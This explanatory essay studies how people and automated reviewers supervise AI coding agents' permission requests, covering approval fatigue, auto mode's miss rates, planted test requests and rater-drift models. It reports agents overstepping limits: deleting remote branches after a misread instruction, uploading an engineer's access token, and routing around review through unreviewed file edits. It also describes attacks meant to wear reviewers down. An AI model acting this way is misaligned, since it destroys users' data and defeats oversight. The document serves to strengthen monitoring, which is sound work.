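The gap doesn't seem to come from a difference in strictness either. A stricter reviewer would also refuse more ordinary actions, but in an earlier test by Anthropic, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, while users refuse 3% of permission prompts. This comparison is rough because many ordinary actions never lead to a prompt. The experiment itself can't settle the matter because it included no harmless commands that resembled dangerous ones, so a reviewer that blocked everything would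 have scored 100%. Still, auto mode seems better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, and correcting for people's strictness wouldn't give them that ability.

The testers worked in the study's own environment, so they had no files or customers of their own to lose. Developers may well be more careful with their own projects. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Each person saw only one planted command, which isn't enough to tell a blind spot from a failure to read the prompt. Anthropic reports one overall rate rather than a rate for each type of danger, and it was testing its own product while making it the default. These limits make 13.6% an unreliable estimate for another team's supervisors, but they seem unlikely to explain a result of 800 against 6.

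Anthropic found a similar pattern in real work when it had a model re-grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

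### Searching a working system

A team can also plant requests in ordinary work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes putting known errors into an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it catches them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a similar test at airports. Systems project recorded images of bombs, guns and knives onto X-rays of real luggage to train screeners and identify those who miss too many. Many countries require this. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could weaken the test.

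A dangerous request planted to test the supervisor should look like the agent's usual work, with real paths and a plausible purpose. The system must block the action even if the supervisor approves it. It must also keep the supervisor's answer out of the agent's training data, or a mistaken approval would teach the agent that the dangerous command is acceptable.

The requests should cover several types of danger, because a supervisor who is good at spotting deletions may still miss leaks. Anthropic's groups of block rules for auto mode are a reasonable starting list: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The requests should also include harmless ones that resemble the dangerous ones.

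A handful of planted requests of each type is too few to show whether a supervisor overlooks that type of danger. If Ruth misses 20% of dangerous commands of some type, the chance that she catches all of 10 planted ones is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even if she catches all 10, her true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. It takes 14 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss when the true rate is 20%, and 59 when it is 5%. With four types of danger, 14 of each makes 56 planted requests, and if one in every 50 prompts is planted, the test would take 2,800 prompts. Pooling several supervisors' answers is quicker but can hide one person's blind spot. A single miss may be a slip, but three misses out of 10 are much stronger evidence of a blind spot, because a supervisor who slips 2% of the time would miss three or more in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

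Planted requests only test for dangers that somebody has already thought of. To find others, an independent reviewer can take a random sample of approved actions and check which files they changed, where they sent data and who gained access. The reviewer should look at these effects rather than at the command, because the command's wording misled Ruth. The sample should include actions that ran under a saved rule or a learned permission.

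Incidents and near misses can reveal dangers that no supervisor or reviewer expected. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes cases where an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction and where another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. For each entry in a log like this, a team can find out which person or rule allowed the action and look for other approvals of the same kind. A near miss, such as a deletion that someone reversed from a backup, is just as informative and does much less harm. The log will contain few leaks even if leaks are common, because nothing goes missing when someone copies a token.

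The team should also check the rater model's residuals for each combination of supervisor and kind of action, since a good overall fit can hide a blind spot. The results depend on how the team groups actions. If it groups them by tool, Ruth's 40 `find` deletions may be hard to notice among 2,000 harmless `find` searches. Grouping by effect puts those deletions with the `rm` commands, where her approvals stand out.

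### Repairing the record

Before changing anything, the team should find out whether Ruth overlooked the danger or accepted it. It can show her one of the commands again and state the effect, for example "this will delete 214 files". If she now refuses, she probably overlooked the danger. If she still approves, she accepts the loss, and her organisation has to decide whether it does too.

If it was a blind spot, the team should remove the affected approvals from the training data, including any that came from a saved rule. Some of the deletions may have been fine, so someone who understands the command can relabel them one at a time instead of the team turning them all into denials. For the rater model, Winsteps suggests splitting the biased element in two. Here, that means treating "Ruth on `find` deletions" as a separate supervisor, so that her mistaken approvals no longer make her look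 more lenient in general or lower the command's estimated risk.

Removing the approvals won't fix the problem for long. With less evidence about the command, a learner like Ou's gateway will tend to ask the supervisor, and Ruth will approve it again unless she has learned what `-delete` does. Her approvals of harmless `find` searches may also keep raising the estimate for deletions that look similar. Someone else therefore has to decide, in advance through a fixed rule or case by case. The team should also check the deletions the agent has already carried out alone.

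A fixed rule works best for actions that the agent rarely needs. Auto mode has "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule must block the action, because an "ask" rule returns the decision to the person who overlooks the danger. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent that tried seven things they hadn't asked for. Those who wrote standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of this overreach than those who decided on each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead did so because the person approved them when asked.

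Rules that match the text of a command also leave gaps. A rule against `find … -delete` won't stop `find … -exec rm {} +`, which can delete the same files. Running the command in an isolated copy and checking what it does is harder to set up but catches both commands.

Sending `find` deletions to Colin is more flexible than banning them, but it helps only if he catches the dangerous ones Ruth misses. The team can give him the same planted requests and count how many of her misses he refuses, since his overall score could be high even if he refuses few of them.

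After a repair, the team should test again with different commands, because repeating the same ones won't show whether the repair works on anything else. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, it shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic and kept others back. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the shared attacks, and Apollo then tested it on the others. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

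### Automated reviewers miss things too

Letting an automated reviewer make all the decisions would probably be better than relying on a supervisor who has stopped reading, but it would still miss some dangers. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode allowed 116 clearly dangerous commands. In the earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test couldn't include a danger that nobody had noticed.

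*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early 2026 version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Those tasks were much harder than ordinary work, so the figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's. The more useful finding is that 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the reviewing model. Auto mode allowed edits to files inside the project without review, and agents often used such edits to get the same result as a dangerous command. A more capable reviewing model wouldn't have stopped these edits, because they were never sent to it.

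A person who clicks through prompts would catch few of the dangers that auto mode misses. In the experiment, people blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems carefully themselves rather than rely on auto mode. To do that, they would need to get few enough requests to read each one.

A second automated reviewer may repeat the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that this is more common among accurate models. Choosing models from different developers does not help much. Gorbett and colleagues inferred models' judgements from their internal activity, and found that pairing different model families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models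 accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of inferring judgements, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team should test the pair it plans to use on its own planted requests.

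## Detecting changes in a supervisor's standards

Suppose Ruth approved 20% of her agent's folder deletions in January and approves 50% of them in June. The agent may have become better at checking that nothing uses a folder. The deletions may be safer because the team now makes nightly backups. Or Ruth may have relaxed. Adding the date *t* to the rater model shows why her approval log can't settle the matter:

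logit *P*(approve) = θ(*t*) − β(*t*) − λ(*t*).

Ruth's logit has risen from −1.39 to 0. Any combination of a more competent agent, less risky requests and a more lenient Ruth fits the log equally well if the changes add up to 1.39. Even if the June requests are exactly as risky as the January ones, we can infer only the change in θ(*t*) − λ(*t*) from the log. An agent that improved by 1.39 logits under the same Ruth would get the same approvals as an unchanged agent under a Ruth who relaxed by 1.39, but only the improved agent would have earned more permitted autonomy.

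### Rising approvals in code review

The same ambiguity appears in real data. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. (The other reviews contained only comments.) Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

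Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, in which people approve by reflex after many good experiences. Reviewers left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, and those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most, but better code would also need fewer comments. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming lenient about everything. That fits habituation to agents and improvement in the agents equally well, since all four of the main agents received updates that year.

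A reviewer's experience predicted approvals better than the calendar date did, which suggests that improvement isn't the whole explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and without one the study can't show how much of the extra trust was deserved.

People may also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new Claude Code users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that experienced users also interrupt their agents more often. Someone who lets an agent run and stops it when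 it goes wrong may be watching closely, but the approval log will show only that they refused nothing.

### Four causes and their remedies

The right response depends on why the approvals changed.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Approvals rise for actions the agent has done well, and checks of the outcomes stay good | Let the agent do more of those actions alone |
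| Fatigue | Approvals rise during a session and fall back after a break | Send fewer prompts and don't learn from the late answers |
| Slow change of standard | Approvals rise over months, even early in a session, with no better outcomes | Ask the supervisor and the organisation whether they want the new standard |
| Abrupt change | Approvals jump or drop after an incident or a move to a new project | Set aside older answers about the affected actions and ask again |

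These patterns can appear even when the supervisor's standards have not changed. Salerno and colleagues list time pressure among the factors that determine how closely practitioners look, so a two-month deadline could produce what looks like a slow change of standard but disappears once the deadline passes. A sudden jump to 100% approval may mean only that the supervisor has turned the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports, and in 80 of them actions had gone through under automatic approval. Some people choose this setting to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

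Fatigue and leniency affect dangerous requests differently. Suppose a tired Colin approves half of all prompts without reading them and judges the rest as before. His approval rate rises from 50% to 75% for one action and from 5% to 52.5% for a more dangerous one. If he had instead become 1.1 logits more lenient, the first rate would also rise to 75%, but the second would rise only to about 14%. Clearly dangerous requests are therefore the best way to distinguish fatigue from leniency. Anthropic used such requests in the experiment where the share that testers blocked fell from about 17% to 5% as sessions went on.

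### Showing the same requests again

Anchor actions can rule out the explanation that requests became safer. A team records 40 borderline deletions, including the state of the files and everything the prompt displayed. It shows them to Ruth in January and again in June, mixed with live requests, without telling her which are which. As with other planted requests, the system blocks the actions and the agent doesn't learn from her answers.

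Because the requests are the same on both occasions, β cancels. Suppose Ruth approves 20 of the 40 in January and 28 in June. Her odds of approval go from 20/20 to 28/12, so the shift is

ln(28/12) − ln(20/20) = 0.85 logits,

with a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20 + 1/28 + 1/12) = 0.47. The 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 1.76, so the test is inconclusive. Ruth may not have changed at all, or she may have changed a great deal. With 160 anchors and the same approval rates, the standard error halves to 0.23 and the interval runs from 0.39 to 1.31, which is clear evidence of a shift.

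If that shift is right, it accounts for 0.85 of the 1.39-logit rise in her approvals of live deletions. Safer requests would account for the other 0.54.

Before it starts, a team should work out how many anchors it needs. It needs about 95 on each occasion to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.85 logits from an even split, and about 260 for a shift of half a logit. Borderline requests are the most informative, for the same reason as in comparisons between supervisors, but a few clearly dangerous ones are worth including to distinguish fatigue from leniency.

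The calculation assumes that all 40 anchors are equally risky and that each answer is independent of the others. Comparing Ruth's two answers to each anchor avoids the first assumption. If the risks are equal, about 14 anchors should change from denial to approval and about 6 from approval to denial, and the paired formula gives the same estimate, ln(14/6) = 0.85. If 10 change to approval and 2 to denial, her total approvals still rise by 8, but the estimate is ln(10/2) = 1.61, with a standard error of 0.77. That pattern suggests that the anchors differ in risk and that comparing totals understated the change.

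It could also mean that Ruth remembers some of the requests. If she repeats her January answer to half of them, about 7 answers will change from denial to approval and 3 from approval to denial. Her total approvals then rise only to 24, and comparing totals gives a shift of 0.41, less than half the true shift. The paired estimate stays at 0.85, but its standard error rises to 0.69. People may remember refusals better, however, because they make fewer of them. If she repeats half of her refusals and none of her approvals, 7 answers change to approval and 6 to denial, and both estimates of the drift fall almost to zero.

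One remedy is to split a larger set of anchors at random and show half in January and the other half in June. This gives up the paired comparison, but the two halves have the same risk on average. Another is to reuse the same anchors but change the folder names and other details that don't affect the risk. This may be necessary anyway, because a request about a project that finished in March will look odd in June.

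Anchors don't completely remove the effect of θ. If Ruth believes that the current agent made the request, she may approve it because the agent has served her well since January. That is reasonable when the request depends on work she can't see, such as whether the agent checked for other users of the folder, but not when the prompt already shows that the folder holds the only copy of somebody's files. When an anchor displays everything relevant to the decision, she has no good reason to answer it differently over time, so a change in her answers is evidence about her standard or her attention. For other anchors, the team needs a separate measure of the agent's competence, such as the share of its actions found to be mistakes when someone checks them.

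### Models in which severity changes

Two rounds of anchors measure severity at two points in time. A model in which severity varies over time can use every dated answer between them. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) treats a rater's severity as a random walk, so each day's severity is the previous day's plus a random step. Each rater has their own typical step size, σ, which is small for steady raters and large for those who drift.

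Uto tested the model on 134 student essays that ten ordinary raters marked over four days. Five more raters marked the essays under instructions, and three of them were told to change their severity from day to day. The model recovered the pattern of all three. The rater told to become stricter moved by about 2.6 logits, and the one told to become more lenient by about 1.3. But one ordinary rater had a step size (σ) of 0.37, slightly more than the 0.33 of the rater who was becoming more lenient on purpose. Step size alone can't distinguish a steady trend from ordinary ups and downs, so an analyst also has to look at how severity changed from day to day.

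The estimated shift depends heavily on how much drift the analyst expects. With only two occasions, a random-walk model shrinks the observed shift by the same formula as partial pooling, with σ as the step size. For Ruth's 40 anchors, the observed shift of 0.85 shrinks to 0.13 if σ is 0.2, but only to 0.69 if σ is 1. In Uto's simulations, a strong assumption of little drift understated real changes, and a weak one made steady raters look erratic.

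The random walk made the severity estimates more accurate, especially when data were scarce. With two raters per essay, the typical error fell from 0.40 to 0.28. But Uto generated the simulated data from the same kind of random walk, so some advantage was to be expected. In the real test, all the raters marked the same essays, which allowed the model to separate severity from essay quality. A team that fits a random walk to Ruth's log alone gets a smooth curve of θ(*t*) − β(*t*) − λ(*t*) but can't tell which term changed.

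*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, October 2026) deals with the order of cases. In its dynamic model, severity on each case depends on the case just before it, but there is no term for a supervisor who gradually becomes more lenient. Applied to permissions, the supervisor's average severity shifts by ρ*a*, where *a* is how acceptable the previous request was, in logits, and ρ is a number specific to that supervisor. If ρ is 0.2, a very dangerous request with an *a* of −3 lowers severity on the next request by 0.6, which raises an action's chance of approval from 50% to 65%. After a very safe request with an *a* of 3, the same action's chance falls to 35%. Anchors should therefore appear in random order, because a change in what comes before them could otherwise be mistaken for drift.

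The model also lets discrimination, a multiplier for how sharply raters distinguish good cases from bad ones, change smoothly over the sequence. Mignemi and colleagues tried this on 100 people who had each rated ten smells. Discrimination mostly increased, from about 0.86 at the first smell to 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, before slipping to 1.05. Ten smells are too few to show what happens after 50 permission prompts, and the sequence terms improved the model's fit only slightly. Allowing for particular raters' reactions to particular smells, and for smells that scored unusually on one of the questions, improved the fit about a hundred times as much.

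The model also has serious limits when applied to supervisors. It assumes one trend in discrimination for everybody, so it would average a supervisor who tires quickly with one who doesn't. Mignemi and colleagues report that estimating individual trends takes many more cases, and that abrupt changes may need a different kind of model. Low discrimination also describes a tired supervisor imperfectly. It moves the approval rates for both safe and dangerous actions towards the middle, whereas a supervisor who clicks through prompts approves nearly all of both.

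### When recent answers count for more

A learning agent needs a simpler rule that it can apply after every answer. Ou mentions two alternatives to the gateway's time-decay term: a sliding window, which uses only the most recent answers, and changepoint detection, which looks for a sudden change in the answers.

Suppose Colin approves 90% of deletions until one of them destroys a customer's data, and 20% after that. Fifty requests later, his average approval rate over the last 200 answers is still 72.5%, and an average with time decay on a scale of 200 answers is about 75%. Changepoint detection compares how likely the latest answers are under the old rate and under a new one. If both rates were known, about five answers would typically be enough to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that the rate had changed, and the agent could then ignore the older answers. In practice the agent has to estimate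 the new rate, which takes longer, but changepoint detection is still much the best of the three methods for a sudden change.

Changepoint detection works less well when a supervisor's standard changes slowly, because there is no break to find. Time decay or a random walk is a better choice in that case. Changepoint detection can also raise a false alarm when the requests change but the supervisor's standard doesn't. For example, if the agent asks to make many dangerous deletions in one morning, a supervisor with a steady standard will refuse several in a row. Before discarding Colin's old answers, the team should check whether he also answers the anchors differently.

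All three methods can make an agent learn a tired supervisor's standards, because the answers given while tired are the most recent ones. Suppose Ruth normally approves 20% of borderline requests, but in a Friday session of 100 prompts she stops reading after the first 40 and approves 90% of the rest. On Monday morning she has rested and is back to her usual standard, but an agent that uses a window of 100 answers estimates her approval rate at 62%.

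Time decay has the same flaw, and Ou's version makes it worse by measuring time in decisions instead of days. With a decay scale of 200 decisions, a single session of 300 prompts cuts the weight of everything before it to 22%, including answers Ruth gave carefully the previous afternoon. The longest sessions, when she is most likely to be tired, therefore have the most influence. An attacker could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down until they approve without looking. If the agent learns from those approvals, it will keep the permissions after the session ends.

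Recent answers deserve extra weight when the supervisor's standard has changed and the supervisor is still answering attentively. A team can get some of the benefit at less risk by measuring the age of answers in days, limiting the weight of any one session, and leaving out answers from late in long sessions. It can also let the agent become more cautious at once but wait for an anchor test before it becomes more permissive, because an unnecessary question about a deletion takes Ruth only a few seconds to answer, while a wrong deletion may lose her the files.

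The team can track the gateway's predictions of approval without interrupting the supervisor. In Ou's simulation, the predicted approval for one fixed action followed both the gradual drift and the sudden reset. A weekly list of these predictions for a few dozen fixed requests would show when the agent is about to start doing something alone. It would not show whether the supervisor's standards have changed for kinds of action the agent no longer asks about.

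### A hypothesis about raters' states

Some conditions may shift many people's judgements at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that this could happen to the people who compare chatbot answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for answers like the ones people preferred. Its hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The model would then learn to give such answers.

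If a fraction *f* of the judgements come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a validating answer by δ, the overall preference for validating answers rises by *f*δ. With *f* at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, it rises from 50% to 53%. Adding raters doesn't reduce that shift, and it adds little precision if raters who share working conditions make correlated errors. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give about as much precision as 48 independent raters. They chose all these values for illustration.

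The paper offers a set of predictions and a plan for testing them, but doesn't claim to have found the effect. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, a related job, and there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. One prediction is that raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material, which only someone with the raters' individual records could check. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions.

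The planned pilot study would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from three successive training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, and measure features such as how early an answer offers validation. The criteria are fixed in advance. One is that the extra validation in answers on distressing topics, compared with neutral ones, must differ between stages by at least 0.3 standard deviations. A positive result wouldn't show that tired or distressed people had influenced the model, because another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the pilot as a test of the measuring instrument.

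Nobody has shown such an effect in permission decisions either, but it would be easy to miss. If a release deadline made Ruth, Colin and all their colleagues 0.85 logits more lenient in the same week, the gaps between them would stay the same, so comparing their answers to shared requests would not reveal the shift. Repeated anchors would show it. A team that already uses them could record how long each session has lasted, when the supervisor last took a break, and any deadline or recent incident, then check whether answers to the same anchors vary with any of these.

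## Deciding which differences to correct

If a team finds that Ruth is stricter than Colin and she has a good reason to be, adjusting her agent to match his would be a mistake.

Suppose each of their agents asks to delete some old log files, which would save $10 in storage. Ruth and Colin both think there is a 2% chance that somebody still needs the files. Recreating them would cost Colin's team $400, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 400 = $8, and the deletion is worth approving. Ruth's team would also owe a customer a refund, which brings its loss to $800 and the expected loss to $16, so she is right to refuse.

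A deletion is worth approving when the probability of harm is below the benefit divided by the loss. That limit is 2.5% for Colin and 1.25% for Ruth. When the probability falls between these limits, Colin approves and Ruth refuses, and Ruth never approves a deletion that Colin refuses. A rater model fitted to their answers will therefore classify Ruth as severe, although both judged correctly. Removing her severity from what her agent learns would cost her team an average of $6 for each deletion like this one.

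Ruth would give the same answers if her team stood to lose only $400 but she believed the chance of harm was 4%, because she would again expect to lose $16. This time she would be wrong about the chance, and correcting her would gain her team $2 per deletion. Her decisions depend on the probability multiplied by the loss, so a reader can't tell from her approval log which of the two explains her refusals.

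### Likelihood, stakes and authority

The team has to find out how likely the harm is, how much it would matter and to whom, and who has the authority to accept it. These questions require different evidence and lead to different corrections.

| Question | Evidence | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the harm? | Outcomes of past actions, trials in an isolated copy | The probability, for every agent that takes this kind of action |
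| How much would it matter, and to whom? | The cost to each person who would bear the loss | Nothing if the supervisor's own team bears it all; otherwise, count the other people's losses too |
| Who may accept it? | Ownership, contracts, the organisation's written rules | Who makes the decision |

The first question has a factual answer, but finding it can take a lot of data. Suppose somebody checks 500 similar deletions and finds that 10 destroyed files people needed. The observed rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.0% to 3.6%. That range includes both Ruth's limit and Colin's, so 500 outcomes don't show that either is right. If the rate stayed at 2%, it would take about 1,300 deletions to show that it is above Ruth's limit and about 3,000 to show that it is below Colin's. Until then, the team can ask both supervisors how many deletions in 100 they expect to go wrong. If Ruth says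 four and Colin says two, they disagree about the facts.

The second question affects how a team should collect overlapping decisions, because the refund is part of the request's context. When Colin gives a second opinion on a request from Ruth's agent, he should treat the refund as if his own team had to pay it.

Authority matters most when a loss would fall on someone other than the supervisor. If the log files are the only copy for both teams, the expected loss is 0.02 × ($400 + $800) = $24. Colin may accept his own team's $8 share, but he has no right to accept Ruth's $16 share for her. His approval should not take effect, and his agent should not learn from it, even if he judged the probability accurately.

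A supervisor can also refuse a request because they lack the authority to approve it. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (Kleijer, Pool and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor who is sure that a trainee can do a task safely but withholds permission because the head of department would not allow it. If Ruth refuses a deletion for that reason, the agent can't infer the deletion's risk from her answer, and her answer may change when she gets a new manager.

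### When low skill looks like strictness

Ruth might also refuse more because she can't tell dangerous deletions from safe ones. Suppose one request in 20 would destroy $400 worth of data, and each of the others would save $10. If she approved them all, she would lose an average of $20 per request and save an average of only $9.50, so she sensibly refuses them all. Colin understands the commands and refuses only the dangerous ones. Ruth therefore looks far stricter than Colin, even though they have the same stakes and the same attitude to risk.

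Making her as lenient as Colin would be harmful. If she approved requests without being able to tell them apart, she would lose about $10 on each one. If the prompt showed her which files each command would destroy, she could approve the 19 safe requests and gain an average of $9.50 per request.

Economists have studied this problem in radiology. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, note that standard methods attribute differences between decision-makers entirely to preferences. Research on judges often makes the same assumption. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) weakens that assumption so that groups of judges can also differ in skill. It describes a judge as jailing a defendant when the benefit exceeds the expected cost.

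Chan and colleagues compared how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia with how often they missed it in more than 4 million potential cases. A radiologist who is merely more cautious should diagnose more patients and miss fewer cases. One who both diagnoses more and misses more among comparable patients must be less accurate. According to SIEPR, the Stanford economics institute where Chan and Gentzkow work, skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Low skill can resemble caution, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, because radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones protect themselves by diagnosing more people.

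A team can make the same comparison with requests whose consequences it knows. In the earlier example, Ruth denied 19 of the 20 destructive deletions and 14 of the 20 harmless lookalikes, while Colin denied 8 and 1. The difference between a supervisor's log-odds of denial for the two kinds measures how well that supervisor tells them apart. It is ln(19/1) − ln(14/6) = 2.1 for Ruth and ln(8/12) − ln(1/19) = 2.5 for Colin. With so few requests, a gap of 0.4 could easily be chance, so there is no sign that Ruth is less skilled. Her extra refusals seem to come from a lower threshold for refusing.

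### What the task requires and what the user wants

People sometimes want an agent to do things that its task doesn't call for, so *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, uses two standards. The first is whether the assigned task required the action. Yan calls going beyond the task overreach. The second is whether the user wants the agent to do that kind of thing automatically, after asking, or never. Booking a requested ride to the airport is part of the task, but a user may still want to be asked before the agent pays for it.

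The study's 113 participants supervised the simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The task required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other 7 were overreach. One group of 34 decided whether to allow each action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed 8 actions and left the participant to decide on the other 10, including all 7 that were overreach. The remaining 35 wrote four rules beforehand, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

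The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with the model blocked 53.9%, and the rule-writers blocked 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rule-writers and those with the model was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

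Most of the rules (114 of 140) were "ask" rules, which postponed the decision. The rule-writers approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, while people who decided on every action approved 40.3%. The rule-writers never saw prompts for anything they had already forbidden. That may explain part of the difference in approval rates, but it can't explain why they blocked less overall. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the study can't test that because the three designs differed in several ways at once.

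Blocking less isn't necessarily worse by the second standard. Across the three groups, people approved 98 of 109 requests to phone the airport and confirm a flight, although nobody had asked the assistant to call. An agent corrected to match the task exactly would lose a permission that people granted about nine times in ten. People were more evenly split on reading private messages, approving 48 of 101 requests, so a single limit would suit only about half of them.

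The rule-writers also approved some overreach actions that they had said, before the day began, the assistant should never take. They received prompts for 56 of these and approved 24. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have stopped paying attention. At the end, participants reviewed the completed actions and marked each one as fine, unwanted or uncertain. A team could add the same review to its own log, since an approval the supervisor later regrets is poor evidence of a preference.

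Both actions in the private data category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing the task required. Yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not have known in advance that both actions would be overreach. Across all four categories, "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 that the task required, all of them outside private data.

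Nobody in the study had real money or messages at stake, and a session took only about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited more than half of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. The 16 rule-writers in the original randomised sample still differed from the first group by 25.0 points, so the late recruits don't explain the result.

Most of the money and data in the scenario belonged to the participant, who therefore had the authority to approve requests involving them. That authority is less clear for the request to delete an old work timesheet, because an employer might still need it.

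### How senior doctors decide

Senior doctors differ in similar ways when they decide what a trainee may do alone. For *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* (2018), Santen, Wolff and colleagues held four focus groups at one American training programme. Participants said some supervisors gave the same trainee more freedom than others did, and one supervisor attributed this to general tolerance for risk.

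The reasons they gave cover all three of the team's questions. One supervisor's last missed diagnosis strongly affected how much freedom the next trainee got. That reaction might correct an underestimate of the danger or produce an overestimate. Insurers require a senior doctor to confirm some care, which limits the supervisor's authority. Fear of complaints and lawsuits is about stakes, but some of those stakes are the supervisor's own rather than the patient's. A software supervisor who gets blamed for every accident and no credit for time saved has a similar reason to refuse too much. The organisation should then change how it assigns blame, because a statistical correction would leave the supervisor just as exposed to it.

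Differences between supervisors account for a substantial part of the variation in trainees' ratings. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 45,526 ratings of how independently 466 ear, nose and throat trainees in Taiwan could work. The trainee accounted for 26.9% of the variation, the supervisor's general tendency to rate high or low for 10.8%, and the particular pairing of supervisor and trainee for 10.4%. Another 40.1% was specific to the occasion or unexplained.

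Correcting for severity would remove the 10.8% but leave the 10.4%, which may come from a supervisor's knowledge of a trainee or from prejudice. The percentage doesn't show which. More ratings from the same supervisor wouldn't remove either part, so even with unlimited ratings across every task and setting, the trainee would account for only 26.9/(26.9 + 10.8 + 10.4) = 56% of the variation in one supervisor's averages. With five supervisors, the share would be about 86%. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the remaining variation simply as measurement failure, since patients and circumstances differ. No two supervisors rated the same encounter, so some of the apparent strictness may come from harder cases.

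Correcting trust towards measured skill makes sense only if trust should follow skill more closely than it does, and the evidence on how closely it follows skill now is mixed. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* (Basehore, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 4,217 evaluations of 353 medical students and found that supervisors' trust correlated with their ratings of the matching skills at 0.70 to 0.77 overall, and at 0.39 to 0.75 within single specialties. But each supervisor gave both ratings on one form, and a supervisor who likes a student may score both generously, so the correlation shows that supervisors are consistent with themselves but doesn't establish that they trust the right students.

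Harrison, Nobleza and colleagues (2026), in *Education Research*, compared trust in 28 nurse practitioners and physician assistants in neurological intensive care with their performance in simulated emergencies. Physicians' trust in them correlated at 0.57 with their scores on a checklist of correct actions. Seventeen of them were also rated by a senior nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and those ratings correlated at −0.02 with the checklist scores.

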